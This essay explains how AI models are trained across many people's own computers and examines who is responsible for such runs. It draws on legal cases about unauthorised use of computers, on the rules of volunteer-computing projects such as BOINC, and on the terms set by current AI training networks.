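# Responsibility for AI training runs spread across people's own computers

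## How a model is trained on many people's computers, and who takes part

Decentralised training means training an AI model over the internet on computers that belong to many independent people or organisations. An early example is sahajBERT, a Bengali language model that 40 volunteers trained in eight days on 91 devices, using a mix of their own machines and free cloud accounts (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021, *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*). Later runs have been far bigger. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports one that produced a model about 500 times the size of sahajBERT.

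Nobody owned all of the machines that trained sahajBERT or supervised them in one building. This makes it hard to say who should answer for harm from such a run, whether the harm comes from the finished model or from the use of somebody's computer without permission. It could be the people who start the run, operate its servers, write its software, own the devices or join. Deciding among them requires knowing what each group does, which depends on how training works.

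### From a batch of text to a change in the weights

A language model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. Training means searching for good values for those numbers, usually starting from random ones. A computer splits a batch of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict a missing token. Chatbot models are trained to predict the next token, whereas sahajBERT was trained to predict one that the software had blanked out.

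Suppose the text reads "she put the kettle on the" and the model gives the true next word, "stove", a probability of 2%. The computer turns this into a measure of error called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is about 3.9. A model that had given "stove" a 50% chance would have scored 0.7. Working backwards through the formula, the computer then calculates for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

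new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

The computers then move on to the next batch. A large model needs many of these updates. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the number at about 235,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. During training, the computers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. A training run is the whole computation from the start to the final checkpoint. Anyone who holds all the weights can run the model and copy it.

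Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model takes about twice as many, so the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure.

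The count matters legally because some laws and proposals, including the EU's AI Act, impose duties when training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that these thresholds assume compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that a rule aimed at the largest runs should therefore also catch the riskiest models.

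### Copies of the model, or slices of it

Data parallelism is one of the two main ways to spread this work over many machines. Every device holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. The devices then average their gradients and all make the same update. SahajBERT was trained this way. Each device accumulated gradients at its own pace until the group had processed a target number of examples, and then the devices exchanged results and made one update. A slow laptop processed fewer examples. Diskin and colleagues note that this is mathematically the same as training with large batches on an ordinary cluster, and their learning curves for the two were virtually identical.

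The drawback is that each device needs enough memory for the whole model, the gradients and the running records that the optimiser (the update rule) keeps for each weight. This requirement keeps ordinary graphics cards out of runs for large models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that most decentralised methods still have this limitation.

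Pipeline parallelism avoids this by splitting the model between devices. A language model consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, so one device can hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Avraham and colleagues split their model into seven such stages. A small piece of a batch goes to a device with the first stage, which computes intermediate results called activations. These go to a device with the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. The error signal then returns along the same route, and each device computes the gradients for its own layers only. Many devices hold copies of each stage and average their weights from time to time, so each stage also uses data parallelism. A separate program, which holds no weights, routes more work to faster devices and skips any that have dropped out.

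The choice between the two designs determines who ends up with the whole model. A participant in a data-parallel run has a full working copy on disk or in memory, and nobody can reliably take it back. A contributor to a seven-stage pipeline has only one stage, which is useless alone, but the organisers may still have all of them. In the Agora run, nodes belonging to the company behind it, Pluralis Research, saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage, so the stages ended up in one place.

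### The trouble with home connections

For years, bandwidth was the obstacle to training a model across people's own computers. Inside a data centre, devices exchange gradients after every batch over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed and asks how large a model could be if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes. A home connection at that speed carries 36 billion bits in ten minutes. Half of those are needed for sending and half for receiving, and each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits, so the model could have only about 600 million weights. That is small, and the exchange would still have to be repeated after every batch. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

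SahajBERT escaped the problem by being tiny. It had 17 million weights, which on the same arithmetic is an exchange of about 18 seconds.

Larger models needed a different method, and the best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The idea comes from federated learning, a technique for training on data that has to stay on people's phones or other devices. Each of *k* workers (a worker can be one machine or a cluster) receives the same weights, θ. It then trains alone for *H* steps, typically 500, on its own share of the data and ends up with its own slightly different weights, θᵢ. Only then do the workers communicate. They average how far each has moved,

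Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (θ − θᵢ),

and a second optimiser applies Δ to the shared weights. This outer optimiser has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of its previous movement. The new weights go back to everyone and the next round starts.

In the main experiment, letting the workers' copies of the model drift apart for 500 steps between exchanges did very little damage. Eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights to a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token, and lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism, with the same compute and an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. A run that made eight times as many updates one after another reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

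Kryś and colleagues give the example of a home connection where a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange takes 60. With an exchange after every batch, the processor is busy for 4 seconds out of 64, or 6.25% of the time. With an exchange every 500 batches, it is busy more than 97% of the time.

Others have since made each exchange smaller as well as rarer. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 instead of 32, and Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, used 4. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, often the largest, while each device keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to a later message. Streaming DiLoCo also sends different parts of the model at different times, so training continues during the transfer. INTELLECT-1 did not do this, and its nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. Pipelines can also send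 less data, and Avraham and colleagues compress the signal between stages about a hundredfold.

Training this way becomes less efficient as machines are added. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 workers to 64, they used eight times the compute, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI, drawing on later and larger tests, estimates that going from one node to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and that by a naive extrapolation, 10,000 nodes would require six times the FLOP for the same result. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) accepts that DiLoCo can match ordinary training on a fixed compute budget, but treats the quality of the averaging as its central weakness. A crowd of home computers is therefore much less useful for training than its combined processing power would suggest, though no longer almost useless, as the 5,000-year figure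 had made it seem. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet still used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest commercial ones.

### Work that feeds training without touching the weights

Some of the most useful work in making a modern model needs hardly any communication between computers. After the main phase of training, developers improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, called reasoning traces, a program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts. Kryś and colleagues say that the model may easily run forward a thousand times for each backward pass that adjusts it.

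A machine that writes traces only has to run the model. It computes no gradients, and the text and scores it sends back are tiny compared with gradients. It can also use weights that are a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this method to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 nodes took part, and according to Epoch AI, the machines that wrote traces used four times as much compute as those that did the training. Later benchmarks suggested that INTELLECT-2 was weaker than the model it started from, and Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the spread-out training was the cause. A related project, SYNTHETIC-2, used scattered machines to produce synthetic data, which is text that a model writes to train other models.

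This makes it harder to say who has taken part in a run. Somebody whose computer writes traces never changes a weight, but the traces make the finished model more capable. The computer's owner may not know that it is contributing to training. People already rent out their home computers to run finished models for others. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes several marketplaces for this, including Salad, which lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active each day. A customer who rents such a card could use the model's answers in a chatbot or to train another model, and the two jobs may look the same to the owner.

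### Distributed or decentralised

The methods above suit very different organisations. A company with five data centres can use DiLoCo to train one model across all of them, and Google DeepMind has kept developing it partly for that purpose. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that with its latest successor, Decoupled DiLoCo, runs on a mix of old and new chips matched runs on a single type. Such a company is still as easy to find and hold to account as before, but forty volunteers are harder to trace and hold responsible.

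Kryś and colleagues propose two terms, distributed training and decentralised training. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates physically distant pools of compute, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community provides the computers and no central entity coordinates them. The researchers also distinguish two ways a network can be centralised. It is algorithmically centralised if every update passes through a single server, and operationally centralised if an organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors it.

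The distinction is good, but the second definition is so strict that almost nothing meets it. Their example is INTELLECT-1, and they also say that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by July 2025. A year later, Avraham and colleagues wrote that their own run "was not decentralized" because it depended on particular nodes that Pluralis controlled, even though anyone with suitable hardware could join. From here on, decentralised training means, more loosely, training on computers that belong to many independent parties. Whether anyone coordinates them has to be established separately for each run.

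Low-communication methods have a third possible use, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it into jobs at different cloud companies, each too small to attract attention. The researchers think the new methods make this much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

### Who does what

Five roles recur in these runs. SahajBERT had all of them.

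| Role | What the role involves | In the sahajBERT run |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Starts the run, sets its purpose, and funds or promotes it | The researchers, who chose Bengali and recruited the volunteers |
| Operator | Runs the services that admit devices, merge their work and save checkpoints | Mainly the researchers, who kept a list of approved participants |
| Protocol developer | Writes the software and rules by which the devices cooperate | The researchers again, using a software library called Hivemind |
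| Host | Has the right to decide what runs on a device | A volunteer with a computer at home; the cloud company, for a free cloud account |
| Participant | Installs the software and commits a device | The 40 volunteers |

One group can fill several roles, as the researchers did here, and some roles can be small. The sahajBERT devices merged their gradients among themselves, which left the operator with few services to run. A few "backbone" computers helped new devices join and stored checkpoints. These could be cheap servers without a graphics card, but at least one had to be online at all times. For a larger sister model, a volunteer who had helped to organise the first run set up the backbone on his own server, so he was both a volunteer and part of the operation. In a permissionless run, which is open to any device that meets technical conditions, the operator does not approve people individually,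 but somebody may still run software that checks each device as it joins.

Host and participant are easy to confuse because at home they are usually the same person. If an employee of an architecture firm installs a training program on her office workstation on a Friday evening and leaves it running all weekend, she is the participant. The firm is the host because it owns the machine, pays for the electricity and decides what software its staff may run, yet nobody has asked for its permission. Host and participant could also be different people in a family. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a plan to train AI on the idle graphics cards of gaming PCs, with possible rewards for their owners. The plan is only a patent so far, but if something like it launched, a teenager could easily accept the offer on a computer that a parent had bought.

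The sponsor can also be hard to identify. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is a model of about 657 million weights, released with random values for volunteers to download and train together. Its model card lists the author as Vxtzq. Vxtzq wrote the software and set the purpose of the run, but a participant who wanted to complain would have only that user name to contact.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

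People who argue about who is responsible for a model often mean different things by "responsible". Suppose someone uses the finished weights of a volunteer-trained model to write scam messages, and a pensioner loses her savings to one of them.

In the simplest sense, being responsible for something means having caused it. The scammer caused the loss, and everyone who helped make the model also caused it in part, though perhaps a very small part. If one of the 91 devices had dropped out, the others would have processed its share of the text and produced almost the same model. Philosophers disagree about whether such a replaceable contribution is a cause at all.

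A person is to blame for harm if they caused it, knew or should have found out about it, and could reasonably have acted otherwise. A volunteer who thought she was helping to build a Bengali language tool is in a different position from one who joined a run whose sponsor had advertised the model as a tool for fraud, even if their computers did identical work.

Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay compensation. It depends on the law of a particular place and often does not match blame. Many legal systems make an employer pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if nobody in management did anything wrong. A person can also behave badly without breaking any law.

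In the last, forward-looking sense, being responsible means having a duty to prevent or repair harm. This duty may fall on whoever is able to act, even if they are not at fault. The architecture firm did nothing wrong over the weekend, but it can remove the program after discovering it on Monday. An operator can stop admitting devices and take down the checkpoints, and a protocol developer can correct the software for the next run. In a data-parallel run, however, every participant may already have a complete copy of the weights, in which case no one can withdraw the model, even if they have a strong duty to do so.

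## Past disputes over the use of other people's computers

Long before anyone trained a language model on home computers, volunteers lent spare processing power to projects that searched radio signals for signs of alien life or tried to crack encryption keys. Companies also saw a way to make money from their customers' idle computers. Some of these arrangements led to a criminal charge, a lost job or a settlement with a state regulator. None involved AI training, but they show whom the authorities pursued when somebody used a computer without proper permission.

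### Staff who volunteered their employer's machines

David McOwen looked after the PCs at DeKalb Technical College, a state-run college in Georgia. In 1999 he installed a program from distributed.net, a non-profit organisation, on machines at several of its campuses. The program used the computers' idle time to work on a public challenge to break the RC5 cipher. The college's hundreds of computers at one point put McOwen at the top of the project's rankings, according to Salon's *Distributed.outrage* (2001).

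Administrators noticed the traffic over the Christmas holidays and suspended McOwen in January 2000. He resigned soon afterwards and believed the matter was closed. In October 2001, after an 18-month investigation, Georgia charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass, one for each office where he had installed the program. The charges carried a maximum sentence of 120 years, as Harrison notes in *The crime of distributed computing* (2001).

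The two sides disagreed about whether McOwen had permission. A spokesman for the state's attorney general told Harrison that written rules barred him from installing outside software and that his supervisors had repeatedly told him to stop. McOwen said college officials had agreed to let him install it. His lawyer denied that there had been any warnings and said he had found no such rules in the evidence.

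McOwen pleaded guilty to all eight counts in January 2002, so no jury decided the case. The Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002) lists his sentence as a year's probation on each count, $2,100 in restitution and 80 hours of community service somewhere without access to a computer. Bonisteel reports in *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (2002) that he would not have a criminal record under Georgia's First Offender Act. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Bonisteel that the state would have struggled to prove McOwen knew he lacked authority. The plea is poor evidence of what a court would have decided, because anyone facing decades in prison has good reason to accept probation, even with a strong defence.

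The second case came to light in Arizona in 2009. Brad Niesluchowski, who ran information technology for the Higley Unified School District, had installed SETI@home on its computers in February 2000. The program, from the University of California, Berkeley, analyses radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Niesluchowski resigned in October 2009 to avoid dismissal, and by December the police were investigating him, according to the East Valley Tribune's *IT boss in big trouble for little green men search* (2009). The district also accused him of taking at least 18 computers home and downloading pornography, so his departure can't be attributed to SETI@home alone.

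Earlier administrators at the school district, including a former superintendent, had known about the program and told Niesluchowski to remove it. He told them he had, and nobody checked. The new superintendent, Denise Birdwell, said she wished someone had acted four years earlier. A host in this position has a fair complaint against the person who installed the software, but a weaker one about the costs that built up after it learned of the program.

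In both states the authorities pursued the person who had installed the program, not the project that received the work. Yet both projects gave people a reason to sign up machines they didn't own, because they ranked contributors publicly. Distributed.net also offered $1,000 to whoever found the key, and Georgia's prosecutors presented this prize as McOwen's motive. The rankings could also expose people who did this. On a SETI@home message board, one user guessed that Niesluchowski, whom they knew only as NEZ, was probably using "some university or corporate system".

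### Companies that used their customers' machines

Unlike McOwen and Niesluchowski, the customers of E-Sports Entertainment (ESEA), a New York company that ran servers for competitive video games, did not know what they were installing. They paid $6.95 a month and had to install an anti-cheating program that also gave the company full administrative access to their computers. In April 2013, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint*, a developer named Sean Hunczak used that access to install code that mined bitcoins on customers' graphics cards. Mining means doing large amounts of calculation in return for newly created coins. The code tracked mouse movements and ran only when the customer was away. Hunczak sold the coins and deposited the proceeds in his own bank account.

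New Jersey sued the company and Eric Thunberg, a co-founder, as well as Hunczak. Thunberg had allegedly supervised the work, contributed ideas and let Hunczak do it on company time. The state also faulted ESEA for giving both men unrestricted access to customers' computers with no policy to prevent abuse. All three defendants settled in November 2013 without admitting that they had broken the law. The company agreed to pay $1 million, of which $675,000 would lapse after ten years of good behaviour. Thunberg was liable for up to $150,000 if the company failed to pay. Hunczak settled separately for $60,000, with $40,000 suspended.

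Juno Online, an American internet provider, had taken a more open approach twelve years earlier. It offered free internet access, was losing money and wanted to sell its subscribers' unused processing power to research institutions and companies, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Juno's Plan for Control of Users' PCs Raises Concerns* (2001). By May, Juno hoped that about a quarter of its 4.1 million active subscribers would take part, according to eWeek's *Strong Medicine* (2001).

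Juno posted the new terms of service on its website on 18 January 2001, two weeks before it announced the project. The terms, quoted in InternetNews' *Juno Settles With NY on Service Agreement*, allowed Juno to install "computational software", require subscribers to leave their computers on at all times and forbid them to disable the program. If a subscriber rarely went online, Juno could make the computer dial in to deliver its results, and the subscriber would pay for the call.

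New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, objected mainly to how Juno had told people. On 5 March the company assured paying subscribers that they would not have to take part in the project. Eight days later it emailed everyone a new agreement that applied the same terms to them, effective immediately. The email ran to fifteen pages, and Spitzer concluded that subscribers could not have voluntarily consented to changes that Juno had neither highlighted nor described. Juno denied breaking the law and said it had meant to include only people who agreed. It paid $30,000 towards the investigation's cost and promised 30 days' clear notice of any material change. By then it had merged with a rival and dropped the project, so no subscriber's computer ever did the work.

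A company that already has software on millions of home computers could add AI training to its terms and treat continued use as consent, and a gaming company could do so quite easily. On Spitzer's reasoning in the Juno case, people would not have agreed to a clause they had no real chance to notice, even if they had technically accepted it. But he and Juno settled, so no court ruled on that reasoning.

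New Jersey also investigated people who had only written the software. At a hackathon in November 2013, four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created Tidbit, code that website owners could paste into their pages so that visitors' computers would mine bitcoins instead of showing adverts. The state sent one of them, Jeremy Rubin, a detailed subpoena the following month. According to EFF (2015), the mining function never worked and nobody mined any bitcoins. The New Jersey Attorney General said an investigator had nevertheless found the code present and active on at least three websites. The state dropped the investigation in 2015 under a consent order. The case shows that a protocol developer can come under investigation before the software has done anything useful, but its outcome gives little guidance on whether software authors are liable for what others do with their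 code.

### What the borrowed computing cost

The sums in these disputes varied widely. In the McOwen case, prosecutors first claimed $415,000, based on a bandwidth charge of 59 cents per second. At that rate, $415,000 would cover about eight days of continuous traffic, but the program hardly used the network. Harrison puts its traffic at roughly one email a day, and the founder of SETI@home told Salon that such programs typically connect for a second or two every few days.

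If each of the 500 computers connected for two seconds every three days over six months, the total would be 60,000 seconds, which would cost about $35,000 even at the state's price. If the college paid a flat fee for its connection, there would have been no extra cost. The state later abandoned the $415,000 figure and asked for what it had paid workers to remove the program from the 500 PCs. If the final $2,100 was for that work, it came to $4.20 per computer. McOwen's own losses were probably larger. *Georgia vs McOwen*, a post by his supporter DanC, estimates them at more than $25,000.

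News reports disagreed about what the Arizona estimate of $1.2 million to $1.6 million covered. McGlothlen's *Space alien search costs Arizona school worker his job* (2009) gives it as the cost of fixing the problem, while Emirates 24/7 described $1 million as a possible electricity bill. De Maesschalck's *System admin fired for installing SETI@home* (2009) quotes a local report in which the figure combines damage, energy use and lost equipment. The East Valley Tribune's account also describes poor cabling, a network too small for the district and missing inventory records, none of which SETI@home could have caused.

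Much of the claim concerned 2,300 processors that the district said had worn out from constant use. Eric Korpela, a SETI@home scientist, replied that he knew of no study showing that heavy use makes a processor fail sooner if it stays within its normal temperature range, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *School IT director loses job over space alien hunt*. Many school computers would need replacing within ten years anyway.

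Electricity is the more plausible loss. SETI@home's director, David Anderson, quoted in the forum thread *How does SETI@Home work?*, put the cost at about $1 a month for a computer that switches to low power when nobody is using it. For 2,300 computers over nearly ten years, that comes to roughly $270,000. The true figure could be higher, since officials said Niesluchowski had set the machines to run all the time, or lower, since the school should count only the electricity beyond what its computers would have used anyway. The project's defenders were right that the cost per machine was tiny, but the total for thousands of machines over a decade can still be a serious expense for a school.

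ESEA's code mined bitcoins on 14,000 computers for about two weeks and earned $3,500, according to the Washington Examiner's *N.J. AG reaches $1 million settlement with gaming company* (2013). That is 25 cents per computer. The company had to pay $325,000, with the rest of the settlement suspended. This was almost a hundred times the value of the coins, as The Register (2013) pointed out. Most of the $325,000 was a civil penalty, while $100,000 went to consumer-privacy programmes and about $19,000 to the state's legal and investigative costs.

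The settlement included no money for the customers, although New Jersey had originally asked for restitution. They could still sue, and some already had, but few people would go to court over a few dollars of electricity. When a sponsor takes a little from each of thousands of people, a regulator's penalty may be the only thing that makes the practice unprofitable.

### Permission for one program is not permission for another

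McOwen and ESEA already had access to the computers they used. McOwen maintained the machines as part of his job, and ESEA's customers had installed its software. The disputes were about whether that access allowed them to put the computers to a new use.

In its case against ESEA, New Jersey quoted its computer-crime law as covering access that is "purposeful or knowing, and unauthorized". The state argued that customers had authorised only a program to catch cheats, so the mining was either unauthorised or went beyond what they had authorised. It also alleged that the code had damaged their computers, but gave no figure for the damage. McOwen's position was less clear, because people could reasonably disagree about how much a technician may install without asking. Tien told Harrison that Georgia's law was broad enough to reach conduct that was not computer fraud, which left much to the prosecutor's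 discretion.

The employee at the architecture firm who leaves a training program running over the weekend is in much the same position as McOwen. Her legal risk would depend on the law where she lives, what her employer had told her and what she could be shown to have known. Written permission from her employer would remove most of the doubt. It would need to come from someone with the authority to give it, and it should describe what the computers will be doing. Birdwell said her district would have supported cancer research but could not support a search for E.T., according to the magazine CIO. A firm might likewise agree to help train a medical model but object strongly to one that writes political adverts.

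None of these cases, however, concerned harm done by the result of the computation. An answer to the RC5 challenge or a strange signal in a telescope recording would have hurt nobody. ESEA's customers objected to how the company had made the bitcoins, not to what anyone later did with them. New Jersey treated these customers as victims, and the Arizona district described itself as one. This suggests that people who never knew their computers were used in a training run would have a strong case for not being held responsible for the model. The cases are much less helpful for judging the volunteers who trained sahajBERT, because they knew what they were joining. If a fraudster used a model like theirs, the fact that the volunteers had allowed the use of their computers would not settle whether they or the run's organisers owed the victims anything.

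## How volunteer-computing and citizen-science projects divide duties

People volunteered to help train sahajBERT, just as others volunteer their computers for scientific projects such as SETI@home. These scientific projects have recruited strangers for more than twenty years, and most now have written rules about what each side must do and who bears the loss if a computer breaks. AI training networks ask people for much the same thing but usually have fewer rules.

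### How BOINC shares out the work

Most of the scientific projects run on BOINC, free software that a team led by SETI@home director David Anderson began writing at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002. Anderson (2019) explains in *BOINC* that Berkeley writes the software but leaves the science to others. Each project, such as Oxford's Climateprediction.net, runs its own server, supplies its own scientific program and decides which calculations to send out. Volunteers' computers contact Berkeley only occasionally, for a list of projects and the latest version of BOINC. Berkeley is therefore the protocol developer, while Climateprediction.net is both sponsor and operator and answers for its own research.

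Volunteers pay for their computers, electricity and internet connections, and scientists pay for the server and the staff who look after it. Anderson estimated that a typical project costs the scientists about $100,000 a year. Several projects of that size each received around a million billion operations a second from volunteers. Renting that much computing power from Amazon for one project would have cost $42 million a year at the prices he used.

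Suppose a retired teacher wants to help with climate research. She installs BOINC, opens an account with Climateprediction.net and attaches her computer to the project. Her computer requests a job from the project's server and downloads a scientific program and its input data.

Before running a program, BOINC checks the project's digital signature. The project makes the signature by computing a short fingerprint of each program file and encrypting it with a private key. BOINC can confirm that the fingerprint matches the file, but only someone with the key can sign a new one. Anderson recommends keeping the key on a computer that never connects to a network and moving files to it on something like a USB drive. That way, a hacker who took over the project's server could not get BOINC to run a malicious program on volunteers' computers. On Windows and Mac computers, BOINC also runs the program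 under a restricted user account that cannot open or change the volunteer's files.

A signature shows only who published a program. The teacher still has to trust the scientists, and she may not be able to inspect their source code, because BOINC does not require projects to publish it. In *Folding@Home security practices*, a forum thread about another volunteer project, somebody asked how to be sure the software was really simulating proteins. One person replied that "you either trust the scientists on the project or you don't".

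The scientists don't have to trust the teacher, because the server usually sends the same job to a second, unrelated computer. If the two answers agree, the project accepts them, and otherwise it tries a third machine. Once a computer has a long record of correct answers, the server checks it less often. A wrong answer could come from a faulty chip or from somebody cheating to climb the rankings. In either case, the project withholds credit for the job and uses somebody else's answer, so it can protect its results without determining whether anyone was at fault.

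The teacher also decides how much of her computer to give. She can restrict BOINC to certain hours, stop it while she is typing and pause the processor at intervals to keep it cool. Where a project supports it, she can refuse work in particular fields or from particular countries. The Arizona superintendent who would have supported cancer research but not a search for aliens could have used such settings to accept one and refuse the other. If the teacher leaves halfway through a job, the server gives it to someone else after the deadline passes.

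All this depends on each project running its server properly. BOINC's *Server security* (2026) warns organisers that, in the worst case, attackers could use a badly protected project to spread malicious software to large numbers of computers. BOINC also lists a more ordinary danger, that a project's own program accidentally deletes volunteers' files or crashes their machines. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the project signs the faulty program itself. Berkeley can supply tools and advice, but only the people running a project can test what they send out.

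### What volunteers agree to

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, tells people to run its software only on computers they own or have the owner's permission to use. It adds that some companies and schools forbid such projects. NFS@Home, which breaks large numbers into prime factors, uses the same sentences in its *Rules and policies*, with only the project's name changed.

This makes it the participant's job to ask the host, as Georgia's prosecutors also held in the McOwen case. That is a sensible starting point, since an operator can't tell from its server who owns a computer. But the operator can see when one account brings in hundreds of machines, and could easily email that person. If SETI@home had done so in Arizona, the school district might have learned much sooner that the program was still running. Some employers have given permission without being asked. By April 2021,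 452 organisations were partners of World Community Grid, a large volunteer project that IBM started in 2004, and were promoting it internally.

The projects are fairly open about the risk of damage. SIMAP's *Read our rules and policies*, written for a protein project at the University of Vienna, explains that any downloaded program might contain dangerous errors and that hackers might have broken into the server. SIMAP says it has tested its programs carefully and signs them on a computer with no internet connection. It also warns that the programs may make some computers overheat, in which case the volunteer should stop or install a utility that limits the processor. The standard BOINC wording on liability rules out compensation for a damaged computer or lost data, so volunteers pay for their own repairs.

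NFS@Home tells volunteers that it will use part of their processor power, disk space and network bandwidth. Climateprediction.net's *Rules and policies* lists the same resources. Neither list includes electricity, the one cost that every volunteer is certain to pay.

Both projects also say that their programs may change from time to time. ESEA got into trouble for treating permission to run one program as permission to run another, but this clause is more limited than that. CPDN ties the work to its own research, so a volunteer who has agreed to help with climate science has little reason to object to an improved climate model, though she could reasonably object to a program that mined bitcoins.

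World Community Grid gives volunteers a wider choice, because it has hosted more than thirty research projects, mostly on diseases. It enrols them in a selection of projects by default and lets them opt out of any. Its default setting is also more cautious than BOINC requires, making the processor rest for two seconds after every three seconds of work. The results go into the public domain, so neither the volunteers nor the sponsor can keep others from using them.

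### When the sponsor changes

In September 2021 IBM announced that it had transferred World Community Grid to the Krembil Research Institute, part of a hospital network in Toronto. Volunteers who had joined because they trusted IBM's engineers with their computers now had to trust a medical research institute instead. The project's purpose stayed much the same, and more than 23,000 people still had active accounts in January 2023.

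BOINC makes such a handover technically easy. It identifies a project by its web address and accepts any program that carries the project's signature. Whoever takes over the address and the signing key can send new programs to every computer still attached to the project. The volunteers don't have to install anything or agree again, and many of them may have forgotten that the software is there.

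This did no obvious harm at World Community Grid, because the old and new sponsors were both respectable and had similar aims. But a medical project might run out of money and sell its address and key to a company that wanted thousands of computers to write reasoning traces for a chatbot. The company could point to the clause about changing programs, though New York's objection to Juno's new terms would apply here too. A better rule would be for the software to stop when the sponsor or purpose changes and restart only after the volunteer accepts the change.

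### Citizen science and its waivers

Lending a processor is one form of citizen science, which also includes counting birds and classifying galaxies. In the United States, the Crowdsourcing and Citizen Science Act of 2017 allows federal agencies to run citizen-science projects with unpaid volunteers. Each agency may decide how formal the volunteers' consent must be, but it must tell them clearly about privacy, intellectual property, data ownership and whether they will receive any compensation. It must also tell them how it expects to use the data, how other people can get it and whether the volunteers may publish it themselves.

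In return, the volunteers must agree to assume all the risks of taking part and to waive any claim against the federal government for injury, damage or financial loss, except in cases of wilful misconduct. A volunteer therefore cannot sue an agency for an injury caused by carelessness alone.

The waiver binds only the people who agree to it. A volunteer who falls off a ladder while checking a nest box can't sue the agency, but a passer-by hit by the ladder has not waived any claim. Likewise, if the organisers of a training run asked every participant to sign a waiver as broad as the American one, it would not affect a claim by a pensioner who lost her savings to a scammer using the model. The Act also covers only projects run by federal agencies, which excludes all the AI networks discussed below.

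The European Citizen Science Association's *Ten Principles of Citizen Science*, published in 2015, are voluntary and focus on treating participants fairly. Under the principles, a project should have a genuine scientific outcome and benefit the volunteers as well as the scientists. Volunteers should receive feedback and acknowledgement, and be able to join several stages of the research if they wish. Project leaders should publish their data where they can and consider legal and ethical questions, including copyright and environmental impact. Someone who only lends a computer takes part in a single stage, so by this standard volunteer computing is a rather limited form of citizen science. The principles call for projects to evaluate their wider effects on society, but give little guidance on who is responsible if those effects are bad.

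David Resnik, Kevin Elliott and Aubrey Miller's 2015 framework for the ethics of citizen science addresses data quality, data sharing and ownership, conflicts of interest, and the exploitation of volunteers. Exploitation can be a concern even when each volunteer uses only a dollar's worth of electricity a month because, on Anderson's figures, a project could spend $100,000 and receive computing that would have cost $42 million to rent. Most volunteers would probably accept this if the result was a freely available treatment for malaria. A company that used donated computers to train a model, kept the weights and charged for access would receive the same benefit but give much less back.

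### What AI training networks ask and promise

Pluralis Research, the company behind the Agora run, describes itself in *What is Agora?* as the host of its training runs. According to its *Quick Start*, a participant needs an account with Hugging Face, a website that stores AI models, and a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Giving an email address is optional. The participant downloads and starts the software, which tests the internet connection, fetches the model's weights and waits in a queue for authorisation.

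The connection must upload at least 200 megabits a second, and Pluralis warns that an ordinary home line is not enough. Epoch AI's figure for a typical home connection is 60. Some people do take part from home, but the guide also explains, step by step, how a complete beginner can rent someone else's graphics card on the marketplace Vast.ai.

Renting out a graphics card separates the host from the participant more thoroughly than any arrangement covered by the Folding@home rules. A student in Ohio might rent a card from a man in Texas and use it to train a model for Pluralis. By offering the card for rent, the owner has given a kind of permission, whether or not he knows what the student is doing with it. He pays for the electricity out of the rent.

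Nous Research, an AI company, designed its Psyche network to depend less on a central server. Nous's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator that runs as a program on the Solana blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. The coordinator keeps the list of participants and determines which data each will train on. But Nous planned to begin with a version that only approved participants could join, and its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* invited people who wanted to train a model to email the company. Nous also chose the first model, which was to have 40 billion weights, and its training text. Someone who joined the first run would therefore have been working on Nous's model, although Nous presents the network as a way to create models that no single entity controls.

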